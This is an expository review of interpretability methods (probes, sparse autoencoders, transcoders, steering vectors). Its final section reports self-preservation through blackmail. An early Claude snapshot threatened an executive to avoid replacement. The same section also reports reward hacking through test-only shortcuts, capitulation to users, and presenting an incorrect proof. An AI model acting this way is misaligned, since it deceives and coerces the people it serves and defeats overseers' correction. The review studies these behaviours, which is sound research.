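Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly by their estimated effect on the answer and then measured their actual effect, which favours the shared features in the comparison with probe-only features. When they ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

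Two further comparisons help us judge how serious this is. The table gives averages over five runs, and the shift in the probe's score is relative to the original score.

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by a learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
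| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features with the largest gradients changed no more answers than removing those most aligned with the probe, so choosing features by gradient does not guarantee a large effect. Gradients describe only the effects of small changes, and removing a feature can be a large change.

The learned mask is the more important comparison because it doesn't use gradients of the model's answer. Training selected features that together reproduce the probe's score, which depends on both how active each feature is and how closely it aligns with the probe. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0 adds nothing to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 10 adds 2. Only three of the mask's 16 features were among the 16 most aligned, yet removing the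 mask's features changed almost three times as many answers as removing the most aligned ones.

This supports the claim that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. But it counts against the stronger claim that the features behind the probe's score mostly don't affect the model's answers, because the mask's features changed both the score and the answers more than any other group did. Tiwari and colleagues accept that the failure is specific to rankings that ignore how active the features are.

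Removing the probe's whole direction also had a causal effect, changing 18.1% of answers, about as many as removing the mask's 16 features. The other answers did not change, although the probe distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Redundancy may explain some of these null results.

### What the changed answers suggest about content

It is doubtful that the shared features act as the model's record of what is true, because removing them changed answers mostly in one direction. In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. Even so, about 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with about 4% of its "False" ones.

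The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes did not make the model more honest either. That drop implies that about 74 of the 90 changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry the signal for truth, so removing them takes away support for the answer "True". But the model was told to answer incorrectly. If it had used these features to work out what was true and then reversed the result, removing them should have pushed it towards "True". The features seem to act more like support for the word "True", at least on this task. They could still represent truth if the model ignored the instruction on many statements, which is possible given how often it answered "True". The experiment gives good evidence that the features affect the answer but much weaker evidence about what they represent.

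The study mainly covers one model, layer and task, and the method does not always apply. When Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for code written to cheat on tests, the SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing SAE features then changed the probe's output on the SAE's reconstruction but hardly changed its output on the real activations.

### Predicting behaviour without explaining it

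An accurate probe can still be useful. Haufe and colleagues contrast the designer of a device that lets paralysed patients communicate through their brain activity with a surgeon. The designer needs accurate predictions, so a channel that records only noise is worth including if it helps to cancel noise in other channels. The surgeon needs to know which tissue supports a function before cutting, and could do serious harm by treating the same channel as the source of the signal.

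A probe that predicts whether a language model will answer correctly can be useful for monitoring, whether or not the model uses the same information when it answers. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions and trained a probe to predict, before the model began its answer, whether any of six attempts would be correct. In LLaMA and Gemma, the probe worked better than a simple measure of how uncertain the model was about its first word, and in Qwen it worked equally well.

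A probe can also be used to decide when to steer a model along a different direction. Steering LLaMA along a mean difference for "unknown" made it decline to answer 44 percentage points more of the questions that it had got wrong inconsistently across attempts, but it also lost 7.5 points of its correct answers. When Sadeghi and Becker steered only on questions that the probe flagged, the gain was 29 points and the loss 2.5. Steering every question more gently, with the same loss, would have gained about 25 points. The probe therefore helped a little, but the uncertainty of the first word was a better trigger in LLaMA, with a gain of 40 points and a loss of 3.4.

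Probes can transfer from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps between the activations of different models, fitted on neutral text. A transferred truthfulness or sentiment probe kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing that the receiving model's own probe had, while a transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The two percentages measure different things, and imperfect maps may explain some of the loss. Still, the results are a reason not to infer that two models produce their answers in the same way because a probe works in both.

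Such a monitor is useful only as long as the correlation holds. The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely endings would have looked like good truth detectors in tests on plain translations alone, but would have given misleading results on negated ones. A filter has another weakness, because it relies on the noise as well as the signal. In the two-activation example, suppose that new inputs give the activations separate noise, 3 in the first and −3 in the second. A true statement then produces (2, −3), and the probe's score rises from −1 to 5, so it classifies the statement as false. A network that reads only h₁ would answer as before.

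## Sparse autoencoder features that the model may not use

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their dictionaries without regard to how later layers use the activations. Critics therefore argue that SAEs find features of the activations, meaning directions that describe a layer's activations compactly. They say these may not be features of the model, because its later layers may not use them.

### Four ways the two can differ

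The data may have structure that the model does not use. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and adds them, and y equals x² in all its data. The activations (x, y) then lie on a curve, and an SAE with enough directions will divide the curve into short segments, with a feature for each. The network does not use the curve, since it would add any other pair of numbers in the same way. Text has many regularities, and a network of limited size can learn to use only some of them. An SAE also has to reproduce any activation that varies, including unused ones like the pair unit in the three-unit network.

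Even when a model uses some structure in its activations, it may divide that structure differently from the SAE. For example, a language model's activations depend on a word's position in the text. Later layers might treat each of the first ten positions separately and lump the rest into groups of a hundred. An SAE that divided the positions into fifty equal stretches would reconstruct the activations well, but few of its features would match distinctions the model uses.

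The SAE may also merge features that the model keeps apart. Suppose that red, blue, square and circle each have a direction of length 1, all at right angles, and that a red square produces the sum of "red" and "square". Two dictionaries of four directions can reconstruct every object perfectly:

| Dictionary | Code for a red square | Sparsity penalty (sum of the code) |
|---|---|---|
| red, blue, square, circle | 1 × red + 1 × square | 2 |
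| red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle | 1.41 × red square | 1.41 |

Training favours the dictionary with one direction for each combination of colour and shape, although later layers may use colour and shape separately. The activations are the same either way, so they cannot show which dictionary matches what the later layers use. The bias towards combinations has limits, since 100 colours and 100 shapes would need 10,000 combined directions but only 200 separate ones.

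Finally, an SAE can find features that are only by-products of a computation. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of a number x with two neurons. One holds x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other holds −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The next layer adds them, so 3 and −3 both give 3. An SAE will find a "positive" feature and a "negative" feature because only one neuron is active at a time, but the next layer responds only to their sum. This is easy to see from the weights when there are two neurons, but much harder in a layer that computes thousands of functions with overlapping sets of neurons.

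### Should we intervene or translate?

Ablating a feature is enough to identify idle directions, since removing them changes nothing. In the other cases, ablation alone is misleading. Removing the "positive" feature on the input 3 changes the output from 3 to 0, which suggests that the output depends on whether the number is positive, but replacing "positive" with an equally strong "negative" leaves the output at 3. Similarly, removing the feature for the curve near (2, 4) changes the sum from 6 to 0, but moving off the curve to (3, 3) leaves it at 6. A useful test has to change what the label describes while keeping the rival explanation fixed.

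Defenders of SAEs also reply that SAE features can be good enough even if they differ from the ones the model uses. If we know how "red square" and "red circle" affect a later component, we can work out how "red" affects it. Critics answer that the same is true of individual neurons, which describe the activations without any error. SAEs were supposed to identify what later layers respond to.

The defenders' reply seems right for explaining a single answer. If a model says "red" when shown a red square, the combined feature explains the answer as scarlet explains the pigeon's peck. The combined feature is too specific, but a square of another colour would have led to a different answer. But translation cannot make a direction explain the answer if no later step uses that direction.

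### Readable features without learned computation

Researchers often judge SAE features by how easy they are to describe. To test this standard, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, based on texts that activated them, and used each description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature.

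In the larger models, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. A network with random weights has learned no computation that could use a feature. But it still passes on information about which word it received, and a feature for one rare word is both sparse and easy to describe.

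The features of the trained models did differ from those of the random copies. They became less tied to particular words in later layers, while the random copies' features mostly kept responding to one or a few words. The study therefore weakens the case for treating the description score as evidence of learned computation, but it does not rule out that many features of trained models reflect such computation.

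In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but kept each feature direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A single feature identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
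| Copying features edits one fact and spares others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test is causal. For example, copying features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Training selects which features to copy, so this test shares a weakness with distributed alignment search. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, training can assemble an effective edit even if few of them are features of the model.

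The term "near random" overstates how random the directions are, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to be learned. With completely random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning does improve the dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

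### Features that track a concept but do nothing

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with known rules. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, as in "plus 3 5". To finish such a sequence correctly, a model must track how many expressions are still missing. They found an SAE feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

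They then fixed this feature at its maximum, zero and the negative of its maximum, and let the model continue. Under every setting, the model added exactly the number of expressions each sequence still needed, which was four, one, two and eight. In a model trained on simple English sentences, fixing a feature for adjectives at various values also had essentially no effect on the proportion of adjectives in the output.

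The arithmetic model must count somehow, since more than 99% of its sequences were valid. Other features may encode the count, or may compensate when one changes. The result shows that the model's output did not depend on this feature alone, which undermines the explanation that it wrote one more expression because this feature was active.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found something similar in an image classifier. The features marked parts of the picture that mattered to the classification, and blurring those parts had a much larger effect than suppressing the features. Suppressing any of the eight features across the whole image never changed the predicted aircraft, so none was decisive inside the classifier.

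*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) audited SAEs on a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. The model represents 22 of them well. For each of these, Bal found the SAE feature whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to the known feature, presented the known feature alone, and checked whether the SAE feature became active. If it never did, Bal called it causally inert, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

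In a first run with a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were inert. The paper's abstract says these matches passed a similarity threshold of 0.90, but SAEs of this kind recovered only about 11% of the features by that standard. A more controlled rerun gives a better estimate. Among matches above the threshold, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one.

The two failures in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999. The toy model saves space by giving some pairs of features opposite directions, which works because the two features in a pair rarely occur together. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and because its code cannot contain negative numbers, that direction was active for only one member. But moving the activations backwards along it restored the other member, and affected that member 200 to 300 times as much as other features.

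So the toy model uses these directions, but the SAE does not show this. This is the reverse of finding a feature that the model does not use, and it means that an inactive SAE feature is weak evidence that the model is not representing the concept.

Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts. Only seven had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those was inert. Seven is too few to estimate how often matches are inert.

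### Sparse feature circuits

Other SAE features do pass causal tests. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the features behind particular behaviours of Pythia-70M. They treat the SAE's description as part of the computation by writing each activation as

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

where dᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ is its strength, b is a constant and ε is the error, the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Because the error stays in, the sum equals the real activation, and the model behaves normally until someone changes a term.

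To measure a feature's importance, they compare two inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a feature with strength a is

IE = m(singular input | do(a = its value on the plural input)) − m(singular input)

A large positive value means that giving the feature its plural value, while the input stays singular, pushes the model towards "are".

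Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every feature. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate it from the gradient, the rate at which m changes with a:

IE ≈ (gradient of m at the singular value) × (plural value − singular value)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all the features at once, but it can be wrong when the response is nonlinear. Suppose m = a² and a rises from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The average gradient along the path from 1 to 3 is 4, and using it gives the correct 4 × 2 = 8. Marks and colleagues used a version of this method with ten points along the path.

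They keep the features and error terms with large estimated effects, together with the important connections between them, and call the result a sparse feature circuit. To test a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. For choosing verb forms, circuits with fewer than 100 terms accounted for most of the model's performance from layer 2 onwards. About 1,500 neurons were necessary to account for half. But some of those terms were errors, and removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Part of the causal story therefore lies in material that has no label.

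The strongest result comes from Marks and colleagues, who edited a classifier based on Pythia-70M. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They found a circuit of 67 features, read the texts that activated each one and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. They then removed those 55 and tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

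| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Retrained after removal | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Ideally, the classifier's answers would match gender only 50% of the time. The researchers chose which features to remove without labelled examples that separated gender from profession, so their reading of the features correctly predicted how removing them would change the classifier. The estimated effects showed which features the classifier used, and the descriptions indicated what those features represented.

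Other studies compare chosen features with random ones, as the Gemma truth-probe experiment did. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed features that seemed to help models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by between 4 and 82 percentage points. In one case, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

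Even plausible candidate features may rarely pass such a test. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tested 89 features on a task where GPT-2 must choose the right name, and limited the expected share of false positives. Six passed, and five of those had published descriptions that fit the task. Some of the other 83 may have effects too small for the test to detect.

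### Do the effects of single features add up?

A circuit that lists features with their separate effects is most useful if those effects add up. In October 2026, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this by taking the 16 most active features on a prompt, removing several hundred different subsets of them, and recording how the model's behaviour changed. They measure departures from additivity with

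SAR₁ = ‖g − Π₁g‖² / V

Here g is the behaviour for each subset, Π₁g is the closest prediction that gives every feature a fixed effect and sums these effects, and V is the variance of g. A value of 0 means the effects add up exactly.

For example, an output might be 1 when one or both of two features are present and 0 when neither is. The best additive prediction is 0.25 with neither feature, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the output is 3/16, so SAR₁ is 1/3.

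Ma and colleagues compared SAE features with rotated directions that span the same space and have the same sum. The effects of the SAE features were closer to additive in all 18 combinations of model and task. For choosing verb forms in Mistral-7B, the median SAR₁ was 0.02 for the SAE features and 0.12 for the rotated directions. This is some evidence that SAE features suit the later computation better than arbitrary directions do. It does not show that the model uses any particular feature, because a feature the model does not use has zero effect and is therefore perfectly additive.

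Effects were much less additive when the researchers added features to steer the model. They combined 16 published steering features in Llama-3.1-8B and measured its responses on a set of 1,400 exam questions. The sum of the features' individual effects left about 64% of the variance unexplained. Including interactions between pairs of features reduced this to 39%.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues had reported in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025) that steering effects add up almost exactly. They generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and steered Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with one or two SAE features at a time. The sum of the separate effects predicted at least 93% of the variation in the joint effect. But they steered with at most two features and measured the result with probes on the final layer, whereas Ma and colleagues combined up to 16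 features and measured responses to exam questions. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

The same study found that effects can be additive without being confined to separate concepts. Most features corresponded to a single concept when judged by correlation, but steering with a feature also changed unrelated concepts. The researchers divided the effect on the intended concept by the summed effects on the others, and for most SAEs the average was about 0.3. That sum covers several concepts, so each one usually changed less than the target. The researchers also set features to five times their highest normal value, which may have exaggerated the side effects. Even so, a label such as "positive sentiment" may describe when a feature is active but poorly predict what changing it will do.

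### Building use into the search

A transcoder is trained like an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its features have to help reproduce what the layer does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both methods on a model with known features. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the SAE's.

A transcoder can still learn structure in the data that the model does not use. If a layer only rotates its input, data that lie on a curve before the layer also lie on a curve after it, and the transcoder can divide both curves into the same segments. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a transcoder may also predict a layer's output by a different mechanism from the layer's own. One proposed remedy is to also train the transcoder to match how the layer responds to small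 changes in its input. Using this match as a measure, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features in Gemma 3 models were close copies of individual neurons, and that the remaining features added little.

These tools also lose part of the computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an 18-layer model in which researchers replaced every MLP with transcoders that can write to several layers. The new model's most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. It can match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only if researchers correct its errors and copy the attention patterns from the original run.

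End-to-end SAEs are trained with a penalty for changes in the model's final output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Encoding a direction that has no effect on later computation therefore increases the sparsity penalty without helping to preserve the output. But as with a trained intervention, the features may produce the right output through computations that the model does not normally use.

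Parameter decomposition goes further by dividing up the network's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads its input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u, and Δ is a small remainder. A second network estimates how important each part is on a given input, from 0 to 1. Training is meant to keep as few parts important as possible while preserving the model's output when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed. It enforces this by searching for the combinations whose removal disrupts the output most.

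Testing combinations of parts matters because parts can cancel out. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5. The method counts both parts as important. It handles overdetermination less well. If either of two parts is enough to produce an output, the method can meet its requirement by counting only one as important, although both are part of the cause under Halpern's definition.

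Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one word. With only those parts left in, the model performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The guarantee about removal was also limited, because a short search for damaging combinations changed the output moderately and a search eight times as long destroyed it.

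If the method worked perfectly, the parts it found would be pieces of the network's own mechanism, and an explanation citing one would not need a separate argument that the network uses it on that input. Researchers would still have to label the parts and show that the labels describe what the parts represent.

### What a label explains before any intervention

Suppose a model refuses a request while an SAE feature labelled "harmful request" is active. Before anyone intervenes on the feature, its label summarises the texts on which it was active, so the label supports an explanation in terms of the input, namely that the model refused a prompt resembling other harmful requests.

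The label also gives some causal information in Lewis's lenient sense, so the feature is a reasonable candidate for testing, and perhaps a better one than an arbitrary direction. But the label does not yet support the claim that the model refused because it represented the request as harmful. The model may not use the feature, the feature may combine harmfulness with something else that produced the refusal, or the model may respond to a broader property, such as any mention of weapons.

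## Does a "desperate" vector explain why a model blackmails?

A label for a direction is more useful for explaining behaviour once researchers have shown that changing the direction changes what the model does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of its own model, reports that strengthening a "desperate" vector made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail someone. The steering results alone don't show that the model acts out of desperation when it blackmails without steering.

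### Emotion vectors and the blackmail test

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They had Claude write short stories in which characters experience each emotion, ran the stories back through the model and derived a vector for each emotion from the activations. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, give a simple formula for vectors of this kind, which they extracted from two small Qwen models:

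v = (average activation for this emotion) − (average activation for the other emotions)

In Claude, each vector was most active on passages that clearly involved its emotion. Anthropic also tested prompts that differed only in a number, to check that the vectors did not just respond to emotional words. When a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to dangerous levels. The vectors track whichever emotion matters most for the current text, including a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood.

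In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that the company will soon replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

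The "desperate" vector became active when the model read emails in which the executive pleaded with a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as the model wrote Alex's response, and spiked when the model noted in its reasoning that "only 7 minutes remain" and decided on blackmail. It returned to normal once Alex went back to ordinary emails.

Steering with the "desperate" vector increased blackmail, and steering with "calm" reduced it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72% with more "desperate" and less "calm", and fell to 0% with the opposite changes. They describe changing both vectors together, whereas Anthropic describes steering with each one, so it is unclear how much of the increase "desperate" alone would produce.

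Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no secret to threaten to reveal. Someone who tried only the large amount might wrongly conclude that anger doesn't promote blackmail. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

Anthropic found a similar pattern for reward hacking, where a model passes tests by cheating. In one example, Claude had to write a function that would add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the test lists, and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

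### Three claims about the vector

Someone who says that the model blackmailed because of its "desperate" vector may mean any of the following:

- Adding the vector can cause the model to blackmail.
- The vector's natural rise caused the blackmail in a run without steering.
- Desperation is the right description of what the vector carries.

The steering experiments are good evidence that adding the vector can cause blackmail, at least in this snapshot of the model and these scenarios. The effect probably isn't due only to the size of the disturbance, because steering with "calm" reduced blackmail and steering with "nervous" seems to reduce it too. The vector is therefore at least instrumentally effective, meaning that adding it is a way to change the model's behaviour.

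### Did the natural rise cause the blackmail?

The steering results are weaker evidence about what causes blackmail in runs without steering. Alcohol makes people more likely to start fights, but someone who started a fight after one drink may have done so for other reasons. Similarly, in a run without steering, the activation of the "desperate" vector may have risen too little to matter, or the rest of the model's state may have been enough to produce blackmail without that rise.

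The fall to 0% is more relevant, because it shows that steering against the vector can prevent blackmail. But steering may do more than cancel the vector's natural rise, so it could prevent blackmail even if that rise wasn't the cause.

A better test would remove only the rise. Let v be the "desperate" vector, scaled to length 1, and let b be its normal level of activity in similar text. The edit is

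h′ = h − max(0, v·h − b) v

Suppose the normal level is 1 and it rises to 3 just before the blackmail. The edit subtracts 2v to return the level to 1, and does nothing when the level is already 1 or lower. Subtracting 5v would lower it to −2, a level that may never occur in a normal run. Researchers already have tools for similar edits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), for example, trains steering vectors for both activation capping and addition.

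The test should start from runs in which the unsteered model blackmailed. Researchers could return to a point just before activation along the "desperate" vector rose, then let the model continue 100 times normally and 100 times with the rise removed. If it blackmailed in 80 of the normal continuations and 30 of the edited ones, the rise made a large difference. If the numbers were 80 and 78, the rest of the model's state was probably enough to produce blackmail, although a backup mechanism might have compensated for the edit. Removing an equally large rise along another direction would show whether the effect was specific to "desperate".

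Where the edit starts matters because a language model's output depends on the text it has already written. If the edit began after Alex had written that only seven minutes remained, that urgent statement would still influence what followed, and the test would miss any effect the vector had on producing it.

Khan and colleagues ran a related test on a simpler behaviour, classifying tweets as positive or negative. They extracted vectors for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, and removed the part of the activations that lay in the space spanned by these vectors. For comparison, they removed random spaces with the same number of dimensions. Removing one space may change the activations more than removing another, so they adjusted how much of the emotion space they removed until both removals changed the activations by about the same amount.

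Probes that used only the emotion vectors classified 89% of the tweets correctly in the smaller model and 91% in the larger one. But removing the emotion space reduced the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random spaces did. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The models seem to use something in these directions to classify tweets, but it may just be the difference between positive and negative, which isn't specific to emotions like joy and anger.

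Identifying the components that link the vector to the behaviour would also help. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) identified neurons and attention heads behind the emotional tone of a model's text, and tested them by ablating and strengthening them. A similar study of blackmail could show which components respond to the "desperate" vector when the model is not being steered.

### Why a reliable signal is not enough

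Research on other directions suggests that such tests are necessary even though the vector tracks desperation well and rises at the right moment.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Adil (2026) studied models that give a correct answer and then switch to a wrong one when the user objects. For each model, they took the average difference in activations between cases where the model switched and cases where it held firm on the same question. In the three models below, this direction separated the two significantly better than directions fitted to shuffled labels. They then removed the direction at every layer.

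| Model | How often the direction ranked a switch above a hold | Change in switches, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the strongest direction had a clear effect, reducing switches from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Adil conclude that how well a direction separates the cases predicts its causal role, while statistical significance does not, but three models are too few to establish this. The interval for the small Qwen model includes the same drop of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter just as much. The evidence for no effect is stronger for Llama.

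Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found no relationship between probe quality and steering effect. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. On one set of questions they used four cues, and steering did not work best for the cues whose mentions a probe predicted best.

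This comparison could easily have missed a relationship, because it used only four cues and the probe scores were between 0.61 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. But steering had almost no effect on the smallest model for any of the three question sets, even though probes predicted mentions much better than chance on one of them. The two studies are compatible because Aamir and Adil removed a direction, while Nguyen and colleagues added one that also differed from the probe's.

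### Is it desperation?

Even if removing the natural rise did prevent blackmail, the vector might represent something other than desperation. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model may instead represent features of the situation, including how many options remain, how likely it is that someone is watching, and whether the consequences are reversible. Desperate characters in stories are usually running out of options, so a vector extracted from those stories would reflect both the emotion and the situation. The Tylenol test can't separate the two hypotheses either, because a larger dose is both more frightening and more dangerous.

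Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In some tests, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them, yet "desperate" rose before reward hacking. In another episode, "desperate" rose while the model tried to prove something unprovable and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that a single hypothesis, that the vectors follow changes in the situation, explains all of this.

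This evidence is inconclusive, because different negative emotions could have different effects and people can feel satisfied with a bad proof. Peiris replies, reasonably, that the emotional hypothesis is hard to falsify if each emotion can have its own effects.

Reducing "calm" led to cheating with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", while increasing "desperate" led to just as much cheating, but sometimes in composed and methodical prose. Peiris thinks real desperation would have shown in the text, whereas Anthropic concludes the vector can influence behaviour without visible signs. The style of the cheating is also weak evidence for either view, since desperate people can be composed.

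Peiris proposes checking whether sparse autoencoder features for reward hacking activate before "desperate" rises. If they do, or if both rise together, Peiris would treat desperation as a correlate of the situation and not a cause of the hack. But a model that responds emotionally to a situation would also have to represent the situation first, so the order of events wouldn't show which hypothesis is right. A better test would separate desperation from a lack of options in the stories, with some characters who calmly accept that they have one option left and others who are desperate despite having many. Researchers could then extract a vector for each property and see which one still promotes blackmail when they hold the other at its normal level.

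Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, show why it matters to compare a vector with those for the closest competing concepts. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges acts by the rules they follow, and another for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on welfare. They derived each from the difference between activations under an instruction to apply that framework and activations under a neutral instruction. They then scored how far the models' answers to moral dilemmas applied each framework, on a scale from 0 to 1.

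Instructions to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, with a gap of about 0.75 to 1 between the two changes, but the vectors moved both scores in much the same way. In the main experiment, the average advantage of using the right vector over its rival never reached the researchers' threshold of 1/12. At the highest dose, between a twentieth and a third of the pairs of answers were identical word for word.

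The explanation lies in what the vectors share, which one can see by writing them as

v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

Here s is the part the two vectors share and d is the part that distinguishes them. If s were (4, 0) and d were (0, 1), the vectors would be (4, 1) and (4, −1), and d would account for 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. In the real models, d accounted for 5% to 8%. The rest mostly corresponds to a general request to apply some ethical framework. Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way. These had less in common and did move answers towards their own tone, so the problem depends on which concepts the vectors represent.

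Khan and colleagues' formula avoids one version of this problem. Subtracting the average for the other emotions cancels anything that all the emotions share equally, but not features specific to the situations in which people become desperate, such as having few options. The result for "nervous" also helps a little. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and agitated, but the two vectors seem to have opposite effects on blackmail, so the effect of "desperate" probably doesn't come from general unpleasantness or agitation.

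Researchers can also test a vector's description by measuring a second kind of behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues worried that their vectors might make the cue more tempting instead of making the model more open about it. In the largest model, steering barely changed the share of answers that followed the cue (from 71% to 70%), but the share of those answers that did not mention it fell from 48% to 42%, which fits openness better than temptation. Similarly, if the "desperate" vector represents desperation, it should make the model more likely to beg or bargain as well as to threaten or cheat.

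Goldenberg and Gross raise a different objection. They accept that the vectors represent concepts of emotions but deny that this gives the model what Anthropic calls functional emotions. Fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and they argue that nothing comparable happens in Claude. Part of their argument is that the structure of the computation is fixed, but this is not decisive. What a language model's attention heads attend to depends on the activations, so an emotion vector could in principle redirect them.

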